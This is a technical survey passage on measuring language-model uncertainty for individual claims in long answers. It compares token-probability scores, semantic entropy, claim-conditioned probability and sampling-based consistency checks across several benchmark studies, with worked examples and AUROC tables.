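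Matching by position may also contribute to the weak ranking of single units. If a model skips one letter in a DNA string, every later letter is one place off, and most of them count as wrong even though the model applied the rule correctly. Its confidence in those letters would be high, with some justification. When Amit and colleagues aligned the answers so that a skipped unit no longer affected the rest, accuracy rose, most of all in first-order logic. They prefer strict matching because a correct number in the wrong row of a matrix is still an error. That reason applies to matrices but not to biographies, where leaving out a sentence doesn't make the rest false. They mention position only as one possible cause of the gap between units and lines. The small gap for DNA is evidence against it, because skipped letters should matter a great deal there.

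### Calibration and the effect of reasoning

Calibration in SALT depends heavily on how one turns the raw score into a probability. When the score was the average token probability of a unit, the ECE rose from about 0.2 near the start of the answers to above 0.5 near the end. Amit and colleagues used part of the labelled data to correct the scores. The lowest ECE came from sorting the scores into bins and replacing each score with the share of correct units in its bin. Binning made the ranking of units worse, no doubt partly because all units in a bin receive the same score.

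ECE also depends partly on a model's accuracy. More accurate models had lower ECE among those that got fewer than 60% of the units right, but higher ECE among the 16 models above 60%.

Amit and colleagues measured the effect of reasoning by comparing ordinary models with reasoning versions of the same design and size, and by comparing ordinary models with and without an instruction to think step by step. With reasoning, accuracy and ECE improved but ranking got worse. In a statistical analysis, the higher accuracy accounted for all of the improvement in ECE.

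It is unclear how much worse the ranking becomes. The main text reports that accuracy rises by 78% and AUROC falls by 23%, both in relative terms. An appendix puts the median fall in AUROC at about 5% for reasoning models, 2% for the instruction alone and 12% for the two together. AUROC falls in every case, but a 5% fall would take it from 0.75 to 0.71, while a 23% fall would take it to 0.58.

A likely cause is that reasoning removes the errors that were easiest to spot and leaves those the model is confident about. The scores also cover only the final answer. If a model has already worked out a wrong number in its reasoning, it can copy it into the answer with a probability close to 1.

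A reader may still be better off with the reasoning model despite its worse ranking. If a model got 40 units in 100 right, a relative gain of 78% would raise that to 71 and cut the errors from 60 to 29. A reader using the weaker model would have to find half of its errors to be left with about as many as the reasoning model makes. The worse ranking matters more where a single undetected error is serious, because the reasoning model's remaining errors are harder to find.

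### Are matrices and DNA strings a fair test for prose?

In SALT, the question contains all the information the model needs, and most errors are mistakes in calculating, copying or keeping track of its place. A wrong birthplace in a biography is usually a failure of parametric knowledge (what the model learned in training). There is no strong reason to expect token probabilities to reveal both kinds of error equally well.

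SALT's own comparisons give this objection some support. Amit and colleagues checked whether the confidence scores that do best on SALT also do best on two established tests. For AIME, a mathematics competition, the agreement was fairly good when they scored SALT by lines, with rank correlations of 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE. For MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that draws more on knowledge, the agreement was weak. The models' accuracy on SALT does correlate strongly with their accuracy on MMLU-Pro (0.84), but that correlation doesn't show which confidence score to use.

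SALT should be easier than prose in one respect, because a matrix entry has no synonyms, and synonyms are one of the main sources of noise in token probabilities. Yet the ranking of single units is still poor. It would be a mistake to apply the figures of 0.45 to 0.7 to biographies, but the SALT results make it hard to blame weak results on bad labels alone. They are also a good reason to ask for the within-text AUROC whenever a study of prose reports only the pooled one.

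## Why do methods for short answers work less well on long ones?

Researchers designed most confidence scores for questions with very short answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *LUQ* that answers in TriviaQA, a popular set of trivia questions, average about two words. The biographies they tested, generated by six models from 2023 and early 2024, average 206 to 307 words and 36 to 52 separate facts, depending on the model.

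### A question with one answer

Suppose someone asks a model in which year Madonna was born, and it answers "1958". The simplest score is sequence probability, the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer:

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $L$ its number of tokens. Since the answer contains only the year, its probability mostly reflects the model's confidence in the year. The length-normalised form averages the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of summing them, which corresponds to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities. Perplexity is the inverse of this mean, so high perplexity means low confidence.

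Wording can distort sequence probability even here. If the model gives a probability of 0.5 to "1958" and 0.3 to "She was born in 1958", each answer looks less certain than the year is. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), deals with this by grouping answers by meaning:

1. The model answers the same question several times.
2. A program puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other.
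3. It estimates the probability $p(c)$ of each group $c$, for instance from the group's share of the answers, and computes the entropy $-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$.

If eight of ten answers give 1958 in one wording or another, one gives 1957 and one gives 1959, the semantic entropy is 0.64. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. This works because the answers can differ in meaning only by giving different years, so any difference in meaning is a sign of doubt.

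### Sequence probability and length

Every additional token lowers the sequence probability. If each token has a probability of 0.95, an answer of five tokens has a probability of 0.77 and one of 200 tokens has about 0.00004. This makes sequence probability a misleading way to compare the uncertainty of texts of different lengths. A text of 150 tokens at 0.95 each is more probable than one of 200 tokens at 0.96 each, even though every token in the longer text has a higher probability.

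*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias on translations, one-sentence news summaries and school mathematics problems. In German-to-English translations by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, uncertainty based on sequence probability rose steeply with length, although translation quality hardly changed by two of the paper's three measures. Dividing by length overcorrected, so perplexity and the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions both fell as translations got longer, though these trends were much weaker than the original one.

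Their remedy is to fit a straight line to uncertainty and length, then keep only the difference from the line:

$$u_{\text{corrected}}(y)=u(y)-(\alpha\,|y|+\beta)$$

Suppose uncertainty normally rises by 0.05 per token, starting from zero. A 200-token text with an uncertainty of 9.5 is then slightly below the expected 10, while a 100-token text with an uncertainty of 6 is above the expected 5. The longer text has the higher raw score, but the shorter one has the higher score after correcting for length.

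Sometimes length really is a sign of lower quality. For example, harder mathematics problems need longer solutions, and the models solve fewer of them. For such tasks, Vashurin and colleagues use labelled examples to estimate how quality changes with length, then add that part of the trend back.

They judged the scores by the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much discarding the most uncertain texts improves the average quality of the rest. It is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. The correction raised the PRR of sequence probability by 0.09 to 0.18 in translation, depending on the quality measure, but by only 0.03 for the news summaries and not at all for mathematics. The tests did not include biographies or reports. The correction makes texts of different lengths easier to compare, but it still gives only one score per text.

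### One bad date among 200 tokens

Averaging also hides individual errors. Suppose an answer has five tokens, four with a probability of 0.95 and one, the year, with 0.05. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 0.53, compared with 0.95 if the year were as probable as the other tokens. In a biography of 200 tokens, the same doubtful year lowers the mean only from 0.95 to 0.94. An error-free biography with slightly less predictable wording and a mean of 0.93 would look worse.

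Correcting for length can't solve this, because the two biographies could be equally long. A method has to score the year separately, which means deciding in advance which parts of the text to score.

### Long texts about one person look alike

Semantic entropy and related methods compare whole answers, and biographies of the same person can be similar overall even when their facts differ. Zhang and colleagues found unexpectedly high similarity between every pair of long answers. In one example, Yi-34B-Chat, a language model from 2023, wrote three biographies of the actor Jonathan Haagensen. In one he is a Dane born in Copenhagen in 1979, and in the others he is a Brazilian born in Rio de Janeiro, in 1983 or in 1974. But all three describe an actor who began in modelling, moved into television and became well known in his country. The older methods that Zhang and colleagues tested assigned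 low uncertainty to these biographies, as they did to a much more accurate set about Chadwick Boseman.

A strict version of semantic entropy would fail in the opposite way. It would group two biographies together only if each entailed the other, so two that each contained a fact the other lacked would be separated. Ten such biographies would form ten groups and have the maximum entropy of 2.30, whether the model knew the person well or not. In both cases the score hardly depends on how reliable the text is.

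In practice, methods for short answers still work to some extent on long ones. Zhang and colleagues compared uncertainty with factual precision, the share of correct claims in each biography, for the three models whose probabilities they could read. The correlations were negative, with magnitudes of 0.17 to 0.29 for sequence probability and between 0.5 and 0.6 for semantic entropy. The average similarity of the sampled biographies did better than semantic entropy for two of the three models. LUQ, which checks each sentence against the other biographies, reached 0.72 to 0.78. Presumably models still produce more varied texts when they have little information about a person, so even a crude comparison of the texts partly reflects their factual precision.

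The NLI models that make these comparisons add errors. Developers mostly train them on short texts, often pairs of sentences. To judge the claim that Boseman was born in 1976 against a 200-word biography, an NLI model has to find the relevant year among the release dates of his films. The contradiction is obvious when the model compares the claim with only the sentence "He was born on November 29, 1977". When Zhang and colleagues compared sentences with sentences instead of with whole biographies, the correlation with factual precision rose by 0.01 to 0.03 for all six models. They attribute the improvement to the shorter texts, but did not measure the NLI model's accuracy directly. If they are right, the effect is fairly small. The number of comparisons also grows with the number of sentences.

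### Different facts without any doubt

Two long answers can also differ because they mention different facts. Of the three Boseman biographies, one mentions his Screen Actors Guild Award, another says that *Black Panther* was nominated for the Academy Award for Best Picture, and the third mentions neither. These differences aren't contradictions, but the biographies also disagree about his birth year, which is 1976 in the first and 1977 in the other two. All three say that he died on August 28, 2020, at the age of 43, so only 1976 can be right. A score for the whole text can't distinguish differences in which facts are mentioned from a disagreement about a date.

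The same problem affects individual tokens. Suppose the model has just written "He went on to play" and gives a probability of 0.4 to James Brown, 0.3 to Thurgood Marshall and 0.3 to T'Challa. Boseman played all three, but the entropy of this choice is 1.09. If the model gives probabilities of 0.6 to 1976 and 0.4 to 1977 for his birth year, the entropy is only 0.67. The score would flag the harmless choice of role before the doubtful date. A direct question about his birth year avoids this because it leaves the model no choice of topic.

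### One label for forty claims

A researcher can usually label a short answer right or wrong and compute an AUROC. A single label doesn't work for a biography of forty claims, because nearly every such biography contains some error. Researchers usually use factual precision instead, as in the correlations above, but it also describes the whole text. An uncertainty score can correlate perfectly with factual precision and still not help rank the claims within a text.

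### How far performance falls

Obeso and colleagues tested several scores on short and long answers by Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, two Meta models from 2024. The short answers were to questions from TriviaQA, and the long ones were to factual questions from LongFact and medical questions from HealthBench. The table gives the AUROC for each score, with a linear probe in the last row for comparison.

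| Score | Model | TriviaQA | LongFact | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 70B | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Perplexity | 70B | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 70B | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Token entropy | 8B | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 8B | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Semantic entropy | 8B | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Linear probe | 70B | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Here, Obeso and colleagues scored individual spans, such as names or dates, rather than whole texts. For token entropy and perplexity, they took the highest value within each span. For semantic entropy, they cut the text off just before the span, had the model continue it ten times for up to twice the span's length, and grouped the continuations by meaning. The fall in performance therefore can't come from multiplying hundreds of probabilities, averaging over a whole text or comparing entire biographies. The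 choice between different true facts is still a likely cause, because a continuation can name another film or treatment without contradicting the original.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because Obeso and colleagues kept only the TriviaQA questions that a model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none. This excludes questions the model gets right only sometimes, which are likely to be the hardest for a confidence score.

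Label errors may also lower the results for long answers, but random errors can't explain the whole drop. The best detector in the study had an AUROC of 0.90 on LongFact. By the formula for random label errors given earlier, this is possible only if $1-a-b$ is at least 0.81. Even at 0.81, a real AUROC of 0.84 would appear as about 0.78, still above the measured 0.71. This argument is weaker if the errors are systematic, because the detector was trained on the same annotator's labels and may have learned some of the annotator's mistakes.

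Probes trained on short answers also work less well on long ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, Obeso and colleagues trained some linear probes only on short answers from TriviaQA and others only on long answers. On LongFact, the probes trained on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than those trained on long answers, regardless of the number of training examples. When tested on short answers, the probes trained on long answers were less than 0.05 behind. This is inconvenient because short answers take much less work to label.

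These models are no longer recent, but the difficulty persists. In the 2026 SALT tests, which also covered newer models, token probabilities and stated confidence were again poor at ranking the individual units of long answers for many models.

### Turning each claim back into a short question

If short-answer methods need a question with one answer, one can write such a question for every claim. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested 19 methods in this way on answers by Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. They used 50 questions from a set of biographies and 50 from the part of LongFact that asks about particular objects, such as people, places or events. They compared three ways of scoring a claim, for example that Boseman was born in 1977:

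- Keep the original request for a biography and treat the claim as the answer to it.
- Have the model write a question for the claim, such as "When was Boseman born?", and treat the claim as the answer to that.
- Have the model write the question and also answer it again. If the new answer matches the claim, the method scores the new answer. Otherwise the claim gets the highest possible uncertainty.

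Re-answering the question generally worked best, and keeping the original request worked worst. For example, semantic entropy depends only on the question, so with the original request every claim in the biography gets the same score. With a separate question for each claim, the scores differ, but they still don't depend on what the claim says. If the model answers "1976" every time, the semantic entropy is zero, and the false claim about 1977 is scored as certain. Comparing the claim with a new answer catches the mismatch, so some of the improvement probably comes from this comparison and not from the uncertainty method applied afterwards.

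Writing five questions per claim and averaging the scores nearly always helped, but it takes much more computation. A biography with 40 claims requires 200 questions and 200 new answers, and a method that samples five responses to each question requires another 1,000 responses. Even with five questions per claim, Bakman and colleagues found lower PRR values than on TriviaQA.

Thresholds also carry over poorly. In a separate test that used only short answers, Bakman and colleagues chose thresholds to catch a given share of Llama-3-8B's wrong answers to TriviaQA. P(True) missed the target share by 0.035 on average when they set the thresholds on other TriviaQA questions, and by 0.255 when they set them on mathematics problems. Semantic entropy was steadier, missing by 0.035 and 0.073. A threshold chosen on trivia questions may therefore be far off for the claims in a report, even if the score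 still ranks those claims sensibly.

### Biographies, reports and summaries

The most important cause probably depends on the kind of text. Biographies of the same person tend to be similar overall, so conflicting details are easy to miss. Most facts in them can also be rephrased as questions with one answer, such as a birth date or a university. That may be why Bakman and colleagues got better results on biographies than on LongFact's wider range of subjects.

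Writers have more freedom over what to include in a report, so two good reports on the same topic may share few facts. These differences in selection are likely to be the main problem. Reports are also often longer, which makes scores for the whole text even less informative. These are inferences from how the methods work, since none of these studies tested reports separately.

Summaries draw on a given document, which limits the choice of facts but doesn't eliminate it. The modest gains that Vashurin and colleagues report on news summaries suggest that length has little effect when a summary is only one sentence long. A long summary would have most of the same problems as a biography. What counts as an error also differs, because a summary can be faithful to a document that is itself wrong.

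The older methods are still competitive when there is only one answer to judge. On TriviaQA, token entropy, which needs no labelled data, had an AUROC of 0.94 for Llama-3.1-8B, slightly above the linear probe's 0.92. These methods can also work when the answer is part of a long text. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Obeso and colleagues had the model write ten full solutions to each problem, extracted the final answers and computed semantic entropy from those alone. For the 8B model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.85, level with the linear probe and well above the 0.72 on LongFact. For the 70B model, it had an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.86 for the probe, which was not trained on any mathematics problems.

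## Can token probabilities be turned into a confidence for a claim?

When a model writes "She has won 20 Grammy Awards", it computes a probability for each token, so turning these probabilities into a confidence takes little extra compute. But the probabilities apply to the original wording, and the splitter has usually reworded the claim. They also depend on how many other topics and phrasings would have fit, which has nothing to do with whether the claim is true.

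### Matching a claim to its original words

The Madonna biography has a sentence that begins "She has won numerous awards" and lists Grammys, a Golden Globe and an Emmy. A splitter might turn part of it into the claim "Madonna has won 20 Grammy Awards". The word "Madonna" has no probability because the sentence uses "She" instead, and the claim's other words are not all next to each other in the text.

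Fadeeva and colleagues gave ChatGPT the claim and the sentence and asked it to list, in order, the words in the sentence from which the claim follows. A good answer here would be "She, has, won, 20, Grammy, Awards". A program then looked up the probabilities of those words. The claims about the Golden Globe and the Emmy also rely on "She has won", so a low probability for "won" would lower the confidence in all three claims.

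For Vicuna 13b, about 5% of matches failed because ChatGPT either declined to answer or listed words that were not in the sentence. Fadeeva and colleagues left these claims out of their results. Excluding them is harder in a program that highlights doubtful text, because an unmatched claim has no score and so stays unmarked, like a reliable one. The 5% includes only the failures that a program can detect. If ChatGPT picks words that are in the sentence but belong to another claim, the program scores the wrong words without warning.

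In *MUCH*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) call a 5% failure rate unacceptable for many applications. Their program cuts the answer at punctuation marks and common function words without rewording it, so every piece consists of original tokens. For example, "The first Carolingian king was Clovis" becomes "The first Carolingian king" and "was Clovis". The cutting takes 0.2% of the time the models need to write the answers. But a piece like "was Clovis" means little by itself, so a checker also needs the question and the rest of the answer. The rules work for four European languages, and Dentan and colleagues applied them to short answers, not to biographies or reports.

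### Four simple scores

Suppose the model's sentence is just "She has won 20 Grammy Awards", and the six words have probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95. After "She has won", the model gave these probabilities to the next word:

| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 |
| twenty | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.20 |
| many | 0.25 |
| several | 0.15 |

Let $C$ be the positions of the $n$ matched words, $p_j$ the probability of the word at position $j$ given all the text before it, and $H_j=-\sum_w P(w\mid x_{<j})\log P(w\mid x_{<j})$ the entropy of the model's prediction there. If the entropy is highest at "20", the usual scores are:

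| Score | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Product | $\prod_{j\in C}p_j$ | 0.13 |
| Mean log probability | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in C}\log p_j$ | −0.34 |
| Minimum | $\min_{j\in C}p_j$ | 0.30 |
| Maximum entropy | $\max_{j\in C}H_j$ | 1.54 |

High entropy means low confidence, while the other three scores are higher for more confident claims. As with whole texts, the product tends to be lower for longer claims, and averaging hides the one doubtful word (the geometric mean is 0.71). The minimum probability and the maximum entropy both pick out the number, but an unusual adjective could affect them in the same way. None of the four scores takes into account why "20" had a probability of only 0.30.

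### Claim-conditioned probability

Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's probability may be spread over several words. The first is that several facts could come next, such as a person's field of study or year of graduation. The second is that the same fact could be worded in several ways. The third, and the only one that is a reason to doubt the claim, is that the model may be uncertain about the fact itself, for example whether the person studied painting or acting.

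Their score, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), is meant to measure only this last kind. It is the probability of the chosen meaning, given the earlier text and the type of fact:

$$\text{CCP}(x_j)=P(\text{meaning}\mid x_{<j},\text{type})=\frac{P(\text{meaning},\text{type}\mid x_{<j})}{P(\text{type}\mid x_{<j})}$$

The meaning is what the text up to this word states, however it is worded, and the type is the kind of fact, such as a number of awards. If each meaning belongs to only one type, the numerator is simply the probability of the meaning. It is then the total probability of the set $M$ of words that would express the same meaning, and the denominator is the total for the set $T$ of words that would give a fact of the same type:

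$$\text{CCP}(x_j)=\frac{\sum_{w\in M}P(w\mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{w\in T}P(w\mid x_{<j})}$$

Nobody has a list of all meanings and types, so an NLI model sorts the words instead:

1. The program takes the ten most probable words at the position, including the chosen one. Many words consist of several tokens, so the language model may have to complete them first.
2. It puts each alternative in place of the chosen word, after the earlier words of the claim.
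3. The NLI model judges whether the version with the alternative entails the version with the chosen word. Entailment counts as the same meaning, and contradiction counts as a different fact of the same type. If the result is neutral, the program drops the alternative.
4. The program divides the probability of the entailing words by that of the entailing and contradicting words together.
5. It gives common function words a score of 1 and multiplies the scores of all the words in the claim.

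In the example, "She has won twenty" entails "She has won 20", and "She has won 7" contradicts it. "Many" and "several" are neutral, since someone who has won many awards may or may not have won 20. The score for "20" is therefore

$$\frac{0.30+0.10}{0.30+0.10+0.20}=\frac{0.40}{0.60}=0.67$$

instead of the raw 0.30. Suppose the alternatives to the other words are only different topics, such as "sold" after "She has", or different wordings, such as "trophies" for "Awards". Those words then score 1, and the whole claim has a confidence of 0.67, compared with a product of 0.13.

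The method raises the confidence in the false claim, but it raises the confidence in many correct claims even more. A correct claim about Madonna's birthplace could also have a product of 0.13, because the model might have given the date first. Its CCP would be close to 1, so a threshold of 0.8 would separate the two claims. In the examples Fadeeva and colleagues examined, the product flagged many more correct claims than CCP did.

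CCP can also solve the problem described above with Chadwick Boseman's biography, where the entropy was higher for a harmless choice between three film roles than for a doubtful birth year. The chosen role scores 1 because the other two don't contradict it, while 1976 scores 0.6 because the other birth year does.

### What can go wrong

The confidence score depends heavily on the NLI model's labels. Fadeeva and colleagues describe "art" and "painting" as two ways of wording the same claim, but "She studied art" doesn't entail "She studied painting". If the language model wrote "painting", a strict NLI model would therefore drop "art" as an alternative. If the language model wrote "art", the probability of "painting" rightly counts towards the claim's confidence, because anyone who studied painting studied art.

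Real NLI models are not always strict. The score in the example would be 0.80 if the model classified "many" and "several" as entailing "20", and 0.40 if it classified them as contradicting "20". The same token probabilities can therefore lead to quite different confidences.

Facts that don't exclude each other are a deeper problem. A person can study both painting and sculpture, so these alternatives are strictly neutral, and the score would leave out the model's uncertainty between them. The score includes that uncertainty only if the NLI model treats the two fields as contradictory, yet the NLI model has to treat Boseman's film roles as compatible, although the two cases are logically alike. The method therefore relies on the NLI model to identify which kinds of questions normally have only one answer. Fadeeva and colleagues acknowledge that developers trained these models for a somewhat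 different purpose and that their performance on other subjects and kinds of text needs more study.

The NLI model also receives only the text up to the word in question. "She has won 7" seems to contradict "She has won 20", but the sentence might have continued with seven American Music Awards, which is compatible with 20 Grammys. When Fadeeva and colleagues included everything before the word in the sentence, instead of only the earlier words of the claim, the AUROC fell by 0.07. The two versions were then nearly identical, and the NLI model labelled too many pairs as entailment.

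Errors early in a text can distort the probabilities of later claims, because each probability depends on all the preceding words, including any false ones. No choice of NLI model can fix this. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, give the example of a model that got a man's profession wrong and then invented a biography to match. When they asked only about his profession in a separate session, the model's answers were inconsistent. Suppose a model gives "painter" a probability of 0.5 and then writes, with a probability of 0.95, that the man went to art school. The second claim looks reliable only because the text already calls him a painter. CCP has the same weakness because its alternatives come from the same predictions.

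### The experiments of 2024

Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on 100 biography prompts in each of four languages. The English prompts asked about people whom GPT-4 had listed as the most famous since 1900, and each biography had at most 256 tokens. These are the AUROC values for the English biographies, with FActScore's labels:

| Score | Mistral 7b | Vicuna 13b | Jais 13b | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
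| CCP | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Perplexity | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| P(True) | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

CCP scored highest for every model, by 0.04 to 0.07. With human labels, it scored 0.68 for a Russian model, 0.66 for Jais 13b in Arabic and 0.64 for a Chinese model, where P(True) scored 0.63.

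The highest figure, 0.78, comes from the small hand-checked English sample on which FActScore reached 0.72. The sample has about 30 false claims, so each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.05, and the gap could easily be due to chance. The sample also seems easier than average, because with FActScore's labels CCP had an AUROC of 0.74 there but only 0.66 on all 3,617 claims from the same model.

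All the scores did worse as Fadeeva and colleagues included more of each biography, going from the first two sentences to the first five and then to the whole text. They suggest that models start with well-known facts and move on to harder ones. The share of correct claims does fall later in the text, but AUROC doesn't depend on that share, so the scores must also be worse at separating true claims from false ones. Errors carried over from earlier sentences would have this effect, though the experiment didn't test for them.

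Changing the details of the method made less difference. Replacing the product of the word scores with their minimum, average or geometric mean lowered the AUROC by 0.01 or 0.02, within the margin of error. An NLI model with 22 million parameters did as well as one with 350 million. Treating function words like any others lowered the AUROC by 0.03, and using five alternatives instead of ten lowered it by 0.02. OpenAI's limit of five alternatives is therefore unlikely to have been the main reason for the weak results on GPT-3.5-turbo, especially as the other scores were close to chance too.

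CCP added 8% to the running time with the larger NLI model and 3% with the smaller one. These figures don't include the time spent splitting the text into claims and matching them to the original words, both of which require further calls to a language model.

### The LM-Polygraph benchmark

Later in 2024, a larger comparison followed from Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*. LM-Polygraph is a software library that implements many uncertainty scores, and its developers include several of the people who designed CCP, so this is not an independent test. GPT-4 labelled between 1,031 and 3,104 claims for each combination of model and language. Its labels agreed with human ones 98% of the time on a small English sample and 89% of the time on samples in the other languages. The table shows AUROC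 values:

| Score | English, Mistral 7b | English, Jais 13b | Arabic, Jais 13b | Russian, Vikhr 7b | Chinese, Yi 6b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Product | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Perplexity | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| P(True) | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Pointwise mutual information | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

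Pointwise mutual information compares each word's probability with and without the prompt, and here it was never better than guessing. CCP came first or tied for first in every column, but it was compared only with other methods that need a single response from the model. Vashurin and colleagues left out methods that sample more responses because they thought that further biographies would differ too much and might not mention the claim at all. Later studies have shown that sampling does work for claims, so CCP's first place only means that it was the best of the single-response methods tested.

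A CCP of 0.67 doesn't mean that 67% of such claims are true. The benchmark also addresses calibration, but only for whole answers. To turn raw scores into usable probabilities, Vashurin and colleagues fit a curve to labelled examples, where a higher score can never get a lower probability. Unlike binning, this preserves the ranking. The method could be applied to claims, but it would need labelled claims similar to those it will later score.

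### Tests by other groups

Dentan and colleagues tested an adapted version of CCP on 20,751 short pieces of text by four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The answers averaged only 24.5 tokens. CCP had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.73 to 0.74 for word probabilities and entropy. SAR, a method that gives more weight to the words that matter most to the meaning, reached 0.75. The test was probably easier than normal use, because Dentan and colleagues discarded every answer containing a claim on which their two labelling models disagreed.

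Even so, CCP found only 48% of the errors at a threshold that flagged 10% of the correct claims. If 30 claims out of 100 were false, it would flag 14 of them and 7 correct ones, and miss the other 16 false claims. It also did worse in the other three languages, particularly Spanish, apparently because its NLI model was made for English.

CCP added 124% to the time needed to write the answers, compared with 22% for SAR and 0.5% for the simplest scores. In the 2024 experiments, CCP added only 3% to 8%. Hardware and the way each program groups its calculations may explain part of the difference. Users can't assume that an implementation will be efficient, and a gain of 0.04 in AUROC may not justify more than doubling the running time.

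The results were worse on long answers. Fan and colleagues tested five open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters on 50 biographies and 50 topics from LongFact. Averaged over the models, CCP had an AUROC of 0.65 on the biographies, barely above maximum entropy at 0.64. On LongFact it fell to 0.53, slightly below both perplexity and maximum entropy. Counting how many of five sampled responses supported a claim gave 0.85 on the biographies and 0.73 on LongFact. Fan and colleagues were promoting a rival method based on sampled responses, but a poor choice of settings alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

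The weak results on LongFact may be due more to the claims than to the token probabilities. For Llama-3.3-70B, Fan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.52 for maximum entropy on LongFact, whereas Obeso and colleagues found 0.71 for the same model and the same kind of score. Obeso and colleagues scored names, dates and similar spans directly in the original text, so they didn't have to match reworded claims to words. Their scores also excluded the connecting words, where entropy is often high only because the sentence could have continued differently. The two studies also used different questions and labels, so the choice of unit may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is a good reason to score the specific detail that could be wrong rather than every word of the claim.

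Turning each claim into short questions, as Bakman and colleagues did, can also make token probabilities more useful. Fan and colleagues had the model answer up to three questions per claim, several times each, and averaged the entropy of the answers. For the five open models, this gave an AUROC of 0.72 on biographies and 0.60 on LongFact, better than the entropy of the original words but well below agreement among sampled responses. The model also has to generate about seven new answers for every claim, which removes the main advantage of token probabilities.

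*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba et al., 2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores, including CCP, on three open models from 2023. The link between uncertainty and error was often weak and varied widely by task and model. Because the study scored whole responses, its results don't directly show how well any method ranks the claims within one text.

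### Access to the probabilities

The product, the mean log probability and the minimum need only the probabilities of the words the model wrote. Entropy and CCP also need the alternative words and their probabilities, and CCP works best if one can run the model further to complete alternatives that span several tokens. All of this is possible with an open model, but with a commercial model it depends on what the provider's interface returns.

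Evidence on commercial interfaces is patchy and dates quickly. It includes the earlier examples of OpenAI's limit of five alternatives in 2024 and the missing probabilities for Llama 4 Maverick. For GPT-4o, Fan and colleagues (2026) report the entropy of answers to short questions, but no results for perplexity, maximum entropy or CCP on long texts, which they say is because the model is closed. A developer therefore has to check the current documentation for the exact model and service before choosing a method. Dentan and colleagues argue that providers should compute the scores themselves, since providers are responsible for the reliability of the text and have full access to the model.

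## What does agreement among repeated answers show about a claim?

If a model writes ten biographies of Madonna, they will probably all give the same birth year, because that fact appeared many times in the training data. An invented detail is more likely to change from one biography to the next. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used this idea to find errors from the model's text alone. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages about people, and human annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences for accuracy. For each passage, they sampled 20 more passages from the same prompt and scored every sentence in the original by how well the samples agreed with it. These scores were considerably better than token probabilities at identifying false sentences. GPT-3 was much less accurate than current models (73% of its sentences contained an error), but later methods still use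 the same approach.

### Comparing a claim with every sample

The simplest method compares the claim directly with each sampled response and averages the results:

$$c(s)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\eta(y_j,s)$$

Here $s$ is the claim, $y_1,\dots,y_m$ are the sampled responses, and $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1 for how well a response agrees with the claim. One can ask a language model whether each response supports the claim and count the yeses, or calculate $\eta$ from an NLI model's probabilities of entailment, $p_e$, and contradiction, $p_c$. LUQ, the method of Zhang and colleagues, takes entailment as a share of the two:

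$$\eta(y_j,s)=\frac{p_e}{p_e+p_c}$$

For a single statement, this equals one minus the score in the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT. LUQ, however, checks every sampled response, not just the original one, against all the others and averages the results into one uncertainty for the prompt. A variant that scores claims instead of sentences raised the correlation with factual precision by 0.02 to 0.06 for the six models tested. Zhang and colleagues caution that the comparison may be unfair, because ChatGPT split the texts both for this variant and for the FActScore labels.

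Suppose the claim is that Madonna has won 20 Grammys, and the model writes five more biographies. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| What the sample contains | Entailment | Contradiction | One minus contradiction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20 Grammys" | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| "seven Grammys" | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| "seven Grammys" | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
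| Nothing about awards | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| "numerous awards" | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| **Average** | **0.21** | | **0.63** | **0.41** |

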